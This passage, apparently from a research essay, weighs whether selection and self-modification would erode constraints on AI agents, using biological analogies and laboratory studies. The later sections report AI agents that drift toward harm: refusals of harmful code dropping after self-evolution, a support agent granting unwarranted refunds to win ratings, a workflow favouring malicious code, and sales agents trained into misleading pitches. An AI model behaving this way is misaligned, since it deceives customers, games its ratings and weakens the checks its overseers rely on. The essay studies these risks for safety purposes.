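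Insects have also evolved ways to evade policing. Some workers of the Cape honeybee lay eggs that other bees don't remove, perhaps because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own queen. The first two are forms of conditional compliance without conscious calculation. Müller and his co-authors are therefore right that imperfect control can select for evasion, but evasion hasn't made policing useless in most honeybee colonies.

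Whether individuals police each other depends on whether they benefit from it. Researchers had looked for worker policing in 41 of the 109 species in the comparative study that Ratnieks describes. They found it in all seven species whose workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of the other 34. An enforcement system for AI agents would similarly need inspectors who gained when other agents obeyed the law, unlike a garage owner who passes a polluting car.

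### Why policing can work without kinship

The biologist Steven Frank argues in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995) that self-restraint based on relatedness isn't enough to produce complex societies and that their members must also police each other. His argument weakens a defender's reply that bodies are a special case because their cells are so closely related.

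Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, sets out the mathematics. Let *z* be how hard an individual competes for its group's resources, and z̄ the group's average. If nobody polices and competing has no other disadvantage, the individual's fitness is

w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄).

The first factor is the individual's share of the resources, and the second is how much the group still produces after competition has disrupted it. Competing harder raises the individual's share but shrinks the total. If *r* is its relatedness to the group, including itself, selection stops favouring more competition when

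(1/z − 1) − r/z = 0,

which gives z = 1 − r. Everyone's fitness is then *r*. In a group with a relatedness of 0.3, competition destroys 70 per cent of what the group could have produced.

Now suppose individuals can spend effort on suppressing each other's competition, at a cost of *c* per unit of effort. Frank shows that policing begins to spread if

r < 1 − c.

Policing can spread with *c* as high as 0.69 when relatedness is 0.3, but only with *c* below 0.1 when relatedness is 0.9. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so they gain less from policing than distant relatives do.

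This answers the objection that enforcement requires kinship, but enforcement among AI agents still faces other obstacles. In Frank's model, individuals benefit from policing because they share in the group's higher output. An AI agent that reports a fraud may gain nothing if another company keeps the savings. Frank also finds that individuals with more resources should do most of the policing, since it takes a smaller share of what they have. If that holds for people and AI systems, large developers and governments are more plausible enforcers than ordinary agents.

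### Soybeans and bacteria

Policing can even work between species. Soybean roots have small swellings called nodules, which house bacteria called rhizobia. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. A plant usually hosts several strains, so one strain could save energy by converting less nitrogen and still benefit from what the others supply.

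In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues made ordinary bacteria act as cheats by replacing the nitrogen in the air around them with argon, so they could supply the plant with almost none. According to UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*, this reduced nitrogen fixation to 1 per cent of normal. In experiments on whole plants, halves of a single root system and individual nodules, bacteria prevented from fixing nitrogen normally had about 50 per cent lower reproductive success, apparently because the plant reduced their oxygen supply.

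The penalised and unpenalised bacteria came from the same strain, so their genes can't explain the difference, although the argon treatment might have had some effect besides stopping nitrogen fixation. Kiers (2006) later varied fixation between about 1 and 100 per cent of the bacteria's potential. The bacteria's reproductive success rose with the amount they fixed, which suggests that the plant penalises bacteria more heavily the less they fix.

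Sanctions have not eliminated poor partners. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that different strains often share a nodule in wild lupines, relatives of soybeans. If a plant can only cut off oxygen to a whole nodule, a cheating strain can escape the sanction by sharing a nodule with cooperative strains. Suppose cheating raises a strain's reproduction by 10 per cent and a sanction lowers it by 50 per cent. Cheating still reduces the strain's reproduction on average unless the strain escapes the sanction at least 80 per cent of the time.

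The soybean can penalise bacteria that fail it because it controls something they need and can detect roughly what it gets in return. It doesn't need to be related to them or understand why they stopped working. Similarly, an AI agent's owner controls computing power and can measure results. But the plant gains nothing by penalising bacteria that damage a neighbouring plant, and an owner may have no reason to stop an agent that defrauds strangers.

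### Honest signals between rivals

Honesty is a costly constraint on an organism that could do better by sending a false signal. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed an explanation for why signals stay honest, which biologists call the handicap principle. A peacock's enormous tail makes it harder to escape from predators. Zahavi argued that only a healthy male can survive with this burden, which makes the tail a reliable sign of health.

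Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó rejected this explanation in a 2020 review, *The Handicap Principle*. They argued that selection favours efficient signals over wasteful ones, and that the mathematical models which had persuaded biologists to accept Zahavi's idea didn't actually support it. A simple version of their point uses three quantities. Let *b* be the benefit of convincing others that one is strong, and let c_S and c_W be what a strong and a weak animal lose by giving the signal. Strong animals signal and weak ones don't if

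c_S < b < c_W.

If an animal gains 10 by signalling (*b*) and a weak animal would lose 15 by doing so (c_W), the signal is honest whether a strong animal loses 8 or nothing. Only c_W has to be high, so a signal can stay honest without honest animals wasting anything.

The European paper wasp is a good test because its signal, the black markings on a female's yellow face, takes very little pigment to make, so Zahavi's explanation doesn't easily apply. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported in *Nature* in 2004 that females with more broken markings tended to be larger and more dominant. They painted some wasps' faces to change how strong they looked, painted others without changing the pattern, and staged contests between pairs that hadn't met. Among the losers, wasps with false faces received considerably more aggression from the winner than the controls did.

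Rivals therefore seem to check a wasp's signal against its behaviour and punish a mismatch. Later field studies in Spain found no evidence that the markings worked as a signal there, so the result may not hold for the whole species. The experiment still supports Penn and Számadó's view that a signal can be reliable because bluffing has consequences.

This distinction also matters for AI agents. If every new agent has to pay a large fee to show it is trustworthy, honest agents lose as much as dishonest ones. A test that honest agents pass easily and dishonest ones usually fail would do the same job with less waste. But the test has to be hard for agents to recognise. The wasps have an advantage over human inspectors here, because a fight tests strength directly, while a conversation with an agent doesn't directly test what it will do when nobody is watching.

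### What could act as the body for AI agents

In bodies and hives, restraint lasts because the larger unit benefits from it and can suppress rivalry among its parts. A body does better when its cells don't compete, as a colony does when its workers don't waste time fighting over eggs. The soybean case is similar, except that the plant and its bacteria reproduce separately. Paper wasps need no larger unit, because each rival has its own reason to test a bluff. A critic of the evolutionary argument can use these examples to predict where AI agents would keep their constraints, but has to say which unit would benefit from those constraints and enforce them, as a body does with its cells.

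For AI agents, the developer is an obvious candidate for the organism's role. It loses customers when its agents sabotage each other or ignore instructions, and it can retrain or withdraw a whole lineage. If it starts every release from one tested model, that model is somewhat like the single cell from which an organism develops. The developer's control weakens once customers can modify their copies or the model's weights are public. A firm that runs many agents can watch them at work more closely than the developer can, and it gains when they cooperate.

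Both candidates are limited because suppressing rivalry inside a unit doesn't make the unit harmless to others. A lion's cells cooperate well, and the lion uses that cooperation to kill gazelles. A firm will remove an agent that steals from it, but it may keep one that helps it deceive a regulator. Constraints that protect outsiders depend on a larger unit that includes them, which makes the state a better candidate than the firm. A state gains when companies within its borders don't defraud each other, and it has courts and police to prevent it. Its own restraint towards other states is less secure, as the withdrawals from the mine treaty show.

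Rainey's paper is about how such larger units come into being. Biologists speak of a transition in individuality when things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. The cells of animals and plants, for example, descend from a partnership between two microbes. Rainey considers three ways in which people and AI systems might form a unit of this kind:

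- AI systems that don't reproduce could persist and change which people have children.
- AI systems that do reproduce could form partnerships with people.
- Parents could pass AI systems on to their children, so that each family and its AI became a single line of descent.

He thinks today's language models broadly fit the first description, since developers retrain and update them but the models don't reproduce independently. In the second case he expects conflicts of interest, which would need policing, sanctions or free choice of partners, as in partnerships between species. This supports the parity objection on one point, because even a biologist who takes evolving AI lineages seriously thinks the loss of constraints isn't automatic and depends on whether such mechanisms exist.

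Rainey's discussion of businesses is less reassuring. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, and markets could select among lineages of companies. Rainey expects these companies to choose, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

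Such a company might have excellent internal discipline, but selection for compliance would remove the employees who might refuse to take part in fraud. Rainey points out that the parts of a new individual lose autonomy in every known transition, and that the founders don't necessarily end up in charge. One of the two microbes in the ancient partnership became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its own genes. He thinks people could end up in a similar position. His argument is openly speculative, and he cites no company that reproduces this way.

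Animals evolved controls on their parts because countless bodies with worse controls left fewer offspring. People designing institutions for AI may not have the advantage of so many trials. Countries can learn from one another's failures, but there is only one world economy, and nobody can replace it with a healthier one. If control over AI agents has to work across the world economy, people will need to get much of it right in advance.

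### Parasites in Tierra

Digital organisms show what can happen when no body constrains the parts. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described the first results from Tierra, his world of self-copying programs. He wrote a single ancestor program of 80 instructions that could measure its own length, claim space in memory and copy itself there. The system introduced random errors into the programs and deleted some, mostly the oldest, when memory filled up.

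Shorter programs took less time to copy, so selection favoured them. One program that evolved had only 45 instructions and no working copy routine. It was a parasite that could reproduce only by running a nearby program's copy routine. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Others evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran the code of one of these hosts, the host redirected the parasite's processing time into making copies of the host.

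These hosts drove the parasites to extinction, and cooperative programs evolved that could reproduce only with the help of similar neighbours. Cheats only 27 instructions long then appeared among these programs and took over their neighbours' processing time. The cooperating programs had no boundary around their group and each reproduced for itself, so there was no larger unit that both gained from the cooperation and could exclude the cheats.

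Ray's system did enforce one constraint: no program could write to memory that belonged to another. The parasites never broke this rule, but they evolved to exploit their neighbours' code by reading and running it, which the rule still allowed.

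## Whether exact copying and fast turnover expose AI agents more

Computers normally copy programs exactly, so Ray had to build random errors into Tierra. Nobody can copy a company exactly, because its managers, habits and contracts exist only once. A defender of the evolutionary argument can treat exact copying as the main difference between AI agents and companies. If small advantages can accumulate among agents but not among companies, agents may lose constraints that companies keep.

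### Why companies evolve so little

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that competition for limited resources isn't enough to produce much evolution. He accepts that incompetent companies go bankrupt, which leaves the survivors more competent than average. But much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, and it can't copy them when it founds a subsidiary. He compares companies to stars. Stars that explode early are missing from the night sky, but a star that burns for a long time doesn't make later stars burn longer.

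Advantages accumulate only if distant descendants still resemble their ancestors. DNA allows this because organisms copy it with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can spread through a population in 768 generations, and another gene that depends on it can then evolve. He thinks that even if companies could copy themselves as faithfully as organisms copy DNA, they would be at most ten generations into their evolution.

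A simple formula shows how poor copying limits selection. Suppose selection weakens the average constraint by *s* in each generation, and copies keep only a fraction *h* of any departure from the normal level. If the constraint is now weaker than normal by *D*, in the next generation it will be weaker by

D′ = h(D + s).

The weakening levels off at hs/(1 − h). If *s* is 0.02 standard deviations, that limit is 0.02 standard deviations when *h* is 0.5 and 1.98 when *h* is 0.99. With exact copying (*h* = 1), the weakening has no limit.

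Poor copying protects a constraint in this way only if the errors tend to restore it, for example because new managers arrive with an ordinary respect for the law. If new managers were usually less scrupulous than the ones they replaced, poor copying would itself weaken the constraint.

Poor copying also can't be the main reason companies obey laws. Even if a company copies itself badly, its managers can drop a constraint whenever they decide to, as managers of American iron ore mines did with strict work rules. Being easy to copy would therefore expose AI agents less than the contrast with companies suggests.

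### Losing a constraint in one step

Yudkowsky was mainly asking whether selection could build complex adaptations, which need many changes in sequence. A reader replied below the essay that a single change can do serious harm. In the reader's example, tiny robots copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one robot loses the circuit, its descendants keep copying themselves without limit.

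Yudkowsky's own way of measuring selection supports this reply. He counts in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A complex feature of a company might take hundreds of bits to specify, and he thinks human designers supply nearly all of them and bankruptcy only a handful. But whether an agent has the rule "never break the law" is a single yes-or-no question, so even very weak selection can settle it. Evading inspectors skillfully is more complex, but a capable agent could learn to do that in training, without selection.

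A new violator may still disappear by chance, since its owner might go out of business or replace it for some unrelated reason. Yudkowsky cites a standard result that the probability of a beneficial mutation spreading through a population is roughly twice its advantage, so a violator with a 2 per cent advantage has about a 4 per cent chance. If 25 such violators appear independently, the chance that at least one establishes itself is about 64 per cent, and with 100 it is 98 per cent. The two-type model leaves out this stage because it starts with violators as 1 per cent of the population.

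### Exact copies also keep their constraints

A population of identical agents has no variation, so selection can't change it. Yudkowsky applies this to microscopic self-copying machines. He discusses a Foresight Institute proposal to encrypt the machines' instructions so that changing one bit would scramble all the instructions. Each machine would pass on the original encrypted instructions, so an assembly error in one machine would generally not reach its descendants.

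DNA is copied accurately, but not as accurately as an AI model can be. The machinery that copies DNA initially makes about one error per 100,000 letters, as Boudry and Friederich note, but proofreading and repair remove most of these errors. Yudkowsky gives the final rate as one error per hundred million letters, at which a child who inherits six billion letters would have about 60 new mutations. Someone who copies an AI model can check the new file against the original and discard it if a single bit differs.

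This accuracy makes enforcement more effective. In the two-type model with 8 per cent detection, violators settled at 5 per cent of the population because one copy in a thousand lost the constraint. If only one copy in a million lost it, they would settle at 0.005 per cent. Without enforcement, accurate copying only delays the first violator. Once a violator appears, it is copied just as accurately, so its copies all lack the constraint too.

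Carl Shulman describes another use of exact copying in a discussion of emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, and people could test such copies exhaustively before relying on them. The copies might later change as they had different experiences, so Shulman suggests that they could agree to be deleted after a limited time.

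The same method could work for AI agents. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of losing its constraint through something it learns. After 100 days without a restart, about 9.5 per cent of such agents would have lost it. If their owners restarted them every morning from a tested version, the share without the constraint would stay at or below 0.1 per cent.

Frequent replacement can protect a constraint if every new agent is copied from the same saved original, because even the thousandth agent is then only one generation away from it. If each agent is instead a modified copy of the one before, the thousandth is a thousand generations away, and small changes can accumulate.

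### Where the variation comes from

The argument from identical copies applies most directly to a model, the trained system that produces text or chooses actions. An AI agent also has instructions, a memory and tools, such as a web browser or access to a bank account. Two agents with the same model can differ in all of these.

Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether variation among AI systems will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes. Since people can detect copying errors easily, deliberate changes and learning are likely to matter more. They happen at very different speeds, roughly as follows.

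| What changes | Usual time needed | Who can change it | Whether copies inherit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, through new training from scratch | Months | Its developer | Yes |
| The model, through fine-tuning | Hours to weeks | The developer, and customers with access | Yes, if people copy the tuned version |
| Instructions | Minutes | The agent's owner | Yes, if the owner reuses them |
| Memory | Continuously, as the agent works | The agent and its users | Only if the owner copies the memory |
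| Tools and permissions | Minutes to days | The owner | Yes, if the owner reuses the setup |

Hendrycks expects people and companies to fine-tune general models for their own needs by training them further on a smaller set of examples. Changing an agent's instructions is much faster. An owner can delete "don't lie" from them within a minute, but removing a model's trained reluctance to lie usually takes further training.

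Agents with the same model and instructions can still behave differently, because many systems choose their outputs partly at random and customers make different requests. Selection can't act on these differences unless something preserves them. If one agent happens to tell a profitable lie and its owner deletes all records of the conversation, the next agent is no more likely to lie. But if the agent saves the tactic in a memory that other agents share, they can all inherit it within hours.

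Selection among instructions may be the fastest way for agents to lose constraints. Suppose a company has 20 sales agents that all use one model. Nineteen have instructions to mention a cancellation fee, and the other, which does not, sells 10 per cent more than each of them. If each set of instructions spread in proportion to its sales, the version that omits the fee would need about 31 rounds to reach half the agents. But a manager who gives all 20 agents the best-selling version spreads it to every agent in one round.

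The model has not changed in this example, so its developer could correctly report that every copy is identical to the one it tested. A developer that wants a constraint to last has to train the model to follow it even when an owner's instructions leave it out. Owners could still search for instructions that get around the training, perhaps by telling the agent to discuss fees only when a customer asks.

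### How long a generation lasts

In a speculative story, Hendrycks imagines AI systems changing their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and passing through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. At an imagined rate of a thousand generations an hour, the 768 generations that Yudkowsky's gene needs would take about 46 minutes. Web browsers, which Hendrycks also uses as an example, change much more slowly. Developers patch them about once a week and make larger changes year by year.

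Selection can go this fast only if results arrive as quickly as new versions do. An agent that fixes software bugs may get a result in minutes, because a computer can run the corrected program. It may take a month to learn whether an advertising campaign worked. A tax authority may not audit a return for years, so agents that prepare tax returns can't go through a thousand generations an hour if selection has to wait for the audits.

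Selection can spread dishonest agents before the audits begin. Suppose owners copy tax agents every week according to how much money they have saved their clients, and the ratio of dishonest to honest agents grows by 2 per cent each week. If the first audit comes after a year, the ratio will have grown to 1.02⁵², or about 2.8, times its starting value. Even if the audit caught every dishonest agent and halved their number, the ratio would still be 40 per cent higher than at the start.

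With one generation a year and the same 2 per cent gain per generation, the same audit would cut the ratio almost in half. Fast turnover thus favours violations that profit quickly and are penalised late. Owners could prevent this by waiting for audits before copying an agent widely, but a competitor that didn't wait would grow faster. Inspectors could instead penalise every descendant of a dishonest agent, if owners kept the lineage records that Rana and Singh recommend.

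Faster copying also leaves institutions less time to respond to violations. With weekly copying, violators in the model without enforcement need 4.4 years to draw level, so a government that takes two years to pass a law would have time to act once or twice. With daily copying, they would draw level in less than eight months, before the law took effect. A developer that could withdraw a faulty AI model overnight would still have plenty of time.

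### How many lineages there are

Selection requires variation. Hendrycks cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in evolutionary theory, for the claim that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. But if a few developers supply the models for most agents, a million agents may belong to only a handful of model lineages, even if their instructions vary widely.

With so few lineages, selection among models can't go on for long. If a market starts with five, four eliminations leave only one, and no further selection among them is possible. Constraints trained into the models are then fairly safe from gradual selection among lineages, but they depend heavily on each developer's decisions.

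Suppose five developers each supply a fifth of all agents, and every agent follows some constraint. If one developer removes the constraint in an update, compliance falls from 100 per cent to 80 as soon as its customers install the new version. In the two-type model without enforcement, compliance takes about 159 generations to fall from 99 per cent to 80. The developer can restore the constraint just as quickly as it removed it. These updates are changes within a lineage, as when five European governments decided to leave the mine treaty.

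Having few lineages makes the outcome less predictable. Suppose each lineage independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its constraint through a bad update. With a thousand small lineages of equal size, about ten will lose it in a typical year, while with a single lineage there is a 1 per cent chance each year that every agent will lose it at once. The expected share of agents affected each year is 1 per cent in both cases. A society can probably cope more easily with a few bad agents every year than with all of them turning bad together.

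Agents from five AI companies may not form five independent lineages, because the companies borrow from each other, especially when some publish their models. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing weakens selection between lineages. It also means that one mistake can affect several developers. If all five companies use the same published method to train their models to be honest, and the method has a flaw, all five companies' agents could fail in the same situation.

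### Copying a rival's strategy

A constrained agent can also survive by copying a better strategy that a less scrupulous rival discovers, without adopting the rival's aims. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to competition between people and AI systems that don't share their goals.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

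Christiano assumes that for any strategy an AI system could use to influence the distant future, people with similar resources have one that gains them about as much "flexible influence". This means money, computing power or other resources that they can later use for whatever they want. Suppose people and the AI systems that serve them control 99 per cent of the world's computing power, and an AI system with other aims controls 1 per cent. If everyone uses the same strategy to grow, people still control 99 per cent at the end.

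He offered this as an assumption for use in arguments, and gave several reasons why it might fail:

- Developers may find it easier to train AI systems to pursue goals that people can easily check, such as profit, than goals like human welfare.
- Groups may find it easier to unite around simple goals than complicated ones.
- People are physically fragile, and those who care about their survival have to spend resources on protecting them.
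- Some aims may be easier than others to persuade people to adopt.
- A party that cares less about destruction can make more effective threats.

In the comments, Christiano added that some people may give their resources to an AI system with different aims because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, saw a conflict between obedience and competitiveness. An AI system that respects its user's immediate wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a rival's complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that he had in mind wishes like "make me money and keep me in control of it", which leave the AI system free to choose the means. Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Broad wishes keep the system competitive,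 but they also make it harder for the user to notice if the system uses illegal means.

The main difficulty in using Christiano's assumption against the evolutionary argument is that the assumption concerns agents with different aims, whereas the constraints that make an agent less competitive often limit its means. An agent that wants to feed the poor can copy the business methods of one that wants to make paperclips, but an agent with the rule "never break the law" can't copy a strategy of undetected fraud.

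A law-abiding agent can still copy its rival's legal methods. Suppose its business grows by 4 per cent a year and the rival's grows by 12 per cent, with 6 of the extra 8 percentage points coming from better logistics and 2 from fraud. The rival's business would double in size relative to the honest one in about nine years. If the honest agent copied the logistics, its business would grow by 10 per cent a year, and the same doubling would take about 38 years.

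Some aims are a handicap even when every method is legal. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that unrestrained evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisations while eliminating everything people care about. Minds that spent time on play, art or friendship might lose out to minds that only worked. In one of his scenarios, digital minds hand more and more of their functions to specialised programs for efficiency, until no conscious being is left to benefit.

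Strategy-stealing suggests that the playful minds should work as hard as their rivals now and play later. If play would take 2 per cent of their resources each round, postponing it removes that handicap. But competition may never end, and a mind that postpones play forever behaves just like one that has no interest in it. An agreement to work less would help if all the rivals wanted leisure, but a rival that wanted growth for its own sake would gain nothing from slowing down.

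Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a global policy that changed which kinds of beings prospered. He thinks this would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, which could range from a democratic world government to a dictatorship. His essay partly supports the parity objection, because he thinks institutions can change the direction of selection. But it implies that local institutions might not be enough, because agents could leave or outgrow any region that restrained them.

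### Comparing the competitors

The comparison depends on what counts as a generation and a lineage. Companies and states mostly change without having offspring, and an AI agent can belong to an old lineage if we trace its model but a new one if we trace its instructions. Several entries are therefore rough, and some are unknown.

| Competitor | Copying fidelity | Generation time | Number of lineages |
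|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Low, even between plants of one firm | No clear generations; half of listed North American companies disappear within ten years | Unknown, but very large |
| States | Unknown; states copy policies but rarely have offspring | No clear generations; about one state in 195 died each year from 1816 to 1945 | About 195 states, not all independent |
| Organisms | About one error per hundred million DNA letters in each generation | From 20 minutes in some bacteria to decades in humans | Millions of species; exact number unknown |
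| AI agents: the model | Exact, unless someone retrains it | Months for a new model, hours to weeks for fine-tuning | Apparently few in wide use; number of independent ones unknown |
| AI agents: instructions, memory and tools | Exact if the owner copies everything; usual practice unknown | Minutes for a change; unknown for a full round of selection | Unknown |

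## What populations of AI agents have shown so far

Nobody has timed a full round of selection among AI agents in ordinary use, but researchers have run selection on small populations of them in the laboratory. People have also published almost two million AI models that others can copy and modify, which leaves a record of descent outside the laboratory.

An experiment tests the evolutionary argument only if some agents leave more copies than others because of how they behave. When a single agent breaks a rule to meet a deadline, the change falls entirely under the Price equation's term for change within a lineage. If owners are copying the wrong agents, fines or better audits can change which ones they copy, but when one agent gives way under pressure, its developer has to train it better or keep the pressure away from it.

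### Generosity over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents built on large language models (LLMs) play a giving game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds they pair up, and one agent in each pair can give some of its units to the other, which receives double that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but an agent that only receives gains more. Before deciding how much to give, an agent sees what its partner last gave and whether the recipient of that gift had been generous.

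After the last round, the six richest agents go on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, for ten generations each time.

On average, populations built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those built on GPT-4o became less generous, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Even the Claude agents succeeded in only three of their five runs. The first generation gave away an average of between 50 and 54 per cent of its units in those three runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed.

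All 15 populations met Lewontin's conditions and played by the same rules, yet some became more generous and others less. This fairly directly supports the critic's claim that the conditions don't determine where selection leads. The result also resembles the case in the two-type model where the outcome depended on how many violators a population started with.

Theorists have worked out when reputation can sustain this kind of generosity. A rule of giving only to those with a good record can hold off free riders if

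q·b > c,

where c is what the giver loses, b is what the recipient gains and q is the chance that the giver knows the recipient's record. Gifts double in this game, so q has to exceed one half, and from the second round on every giver sees part of the record. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record from three past gifts to one, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and didn't grow at all among the Gemini agents. As with companies, the constraint did better where others could see a violation.

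In another version, givers could punish by giving up one unit for every two they took away. The Claude populations became richer, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. The Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer, so the option to punish didn't help every population.

Something other than selection may have made the Claude agents more generous. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to shift generosity in one direction whenever it rewrites a strategy, generosity will drift in that direction even if the survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes accept that they can't rule this out.

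A follow-up, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), adds the control this requires, a neutral condition in which agents inherit from each other without selection. Its agents also aren't told the rules of their market. In the earlier game, agents knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) covers more recent models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) in three games where an individual can gain at the group's expense. Simulated users copy other users' successful agents. In large groups, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games, and the groups did badly. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in two of the games.

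Group size could matter for two reasons. Suppose each unit paid into a common pot doubles and the group shares the pot equally. A contributor gets back half of what it pays in if the group has four members, but only 2 per cent if it has 100, so it loses almost twice as much per unit in the larger group. Small groups also differ more from each other by chance. If half of all agents cooperate, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators, who do well enough for others to copy them. A random group of 100 will almost never consist entirely of cooperators.

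This is the best laboratory evidence that imitation among AI agents can erode a constraint that puts them at a disadvantage over many generations. But the simulated users have no loyalty to a product, pay nothing to switch and care only about payoffs, so the model leaves out much of what slows selection among companies. Human volunteers in similar games also usually contribute less as the rounds go by, though the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2000 that they contribute much more when they can punish free riders. The parity objection therefore applies to this experiment too, since people also struggle to cooperate in such games but often cooperate in large groups outside the laboratory.

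### Training models on whatever wins

Selection can also act on what an agent writes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win customers, voters and readers. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each model went through the material once, so there was only one round of selection among messages, with no later generations.

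Although the models were instructed to be truthful, harmful content, such as misleading sales pitches or false claims in campaign messages, increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

Some of the percentages make small changes sound alarming. Misleading pitches from the Llama model rose by 14 per cent with the second kind of training, but only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. The increase was larger in the Qwen model's social media posts, where the share containing false information almost tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. With the same training, that share fell in the Llama model's posts, from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

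The paper's summary also combines results from different models. For elections, it pairs the Llama model's gain of 4.9 percentage points in vote share with the Qwen model's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation. The training that caused that rise raised the Qwen model's vote share by only 2.4 points.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The increases in misleading pitches and populism therefore look fairly robust, while the other results seem to depend on the audience.

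The simulated customers saw only the pitches. They couldn't check a claim against the product, return it or warn other buyers. In one case the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real shop that did this often would have to deal with refunds and bad reviews. El and Zou also tested the Llama model's pitches on real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they too judged only the pitches.

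The study also includes a small example of enforcement. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's own service, OpenAI rejected the job that used election material. They found no comparable limit on training for sales or social media. A developer that monitors how customers train its models can evidently stop them from producing some kinds of agent.

### Agents that change themselves

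Some agents change as they work, by training on their own outputs, keeping notes or revising the steps they follow. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether such agents keep the safety training they started with. One coding agent initially refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and saved notes on strategies from its earlier attempts. With these notes, it refused 54.4 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

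In another test, a customer-service agent kept a memory of 100 rounds of simulated conversation. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. In the next ten, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. A single rewarded mistake was enough to cause this change, without competition from other agents. Restarting the agent from a tested version would have erased what it had learned.

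One of the tests does involve selection. Over 20 rounds, a program varied an agent's workflow (the sequence of steps it follows) and searched for the version that did best on programming exercises. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although harmfulness played no part in the scoring. The winning workflow generated three answers to each request and combined them in a step that could favour the most detailed one. In one case, that step favoured malicious code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

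The Price equation predicts this when more capable variants tend to have weaker constraints. Boudry's chess programs showed no such link. One workflow search on one model can't establish how common the link is, but it shows that selection for capability can weaken a constraint quickly, even without competing companies or any intention to remove it. An instruction to consider safety in the combining step raised refusals only to 13.1 per cent.

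Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that a society of agents can't keep improving itself, stay closed to outside influence and also remain safe. Let S stand for human standards of safety and Θ_t for the state of all the agents after round t. If nothing enters from outside, the information that the agents hold about S can't grow:

I(S; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(S; Θ_t).

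But the inequality allows the information to stay the same, and a population that copied a safe agent exactly would keep all of it. Wang and colleagues get a decline by adding the effects of limited sampling. Suppose a certain kind of refusal makes up one in a thousand of the agents' outputs, and the next version learns from 1,000 outputs. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is such a refusal, and behaviour missing from the training examples can fade.

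That is a plausible account of how agents could lose constraints by accident, though it doesn't show that the loss is inevitable. It applies even to constraints that put no agent at a disadvantage, so it describes a different danger from the one in the evolutionary argument.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents built on a small Qwen model spent 20 rounds training on questions and answers they had written themselves. Over that training, the average harmfulness of their answers to harmful requests designed to get past their safety training rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The agents also did worse on a test of truthfulness. Their defences were already weak at the start, so the experiment does not show good defences collapsing. It also excluded outside correction by design. Wang and colleagues recommend restoring it through outside checks on training data and regular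 returns to a tested version.

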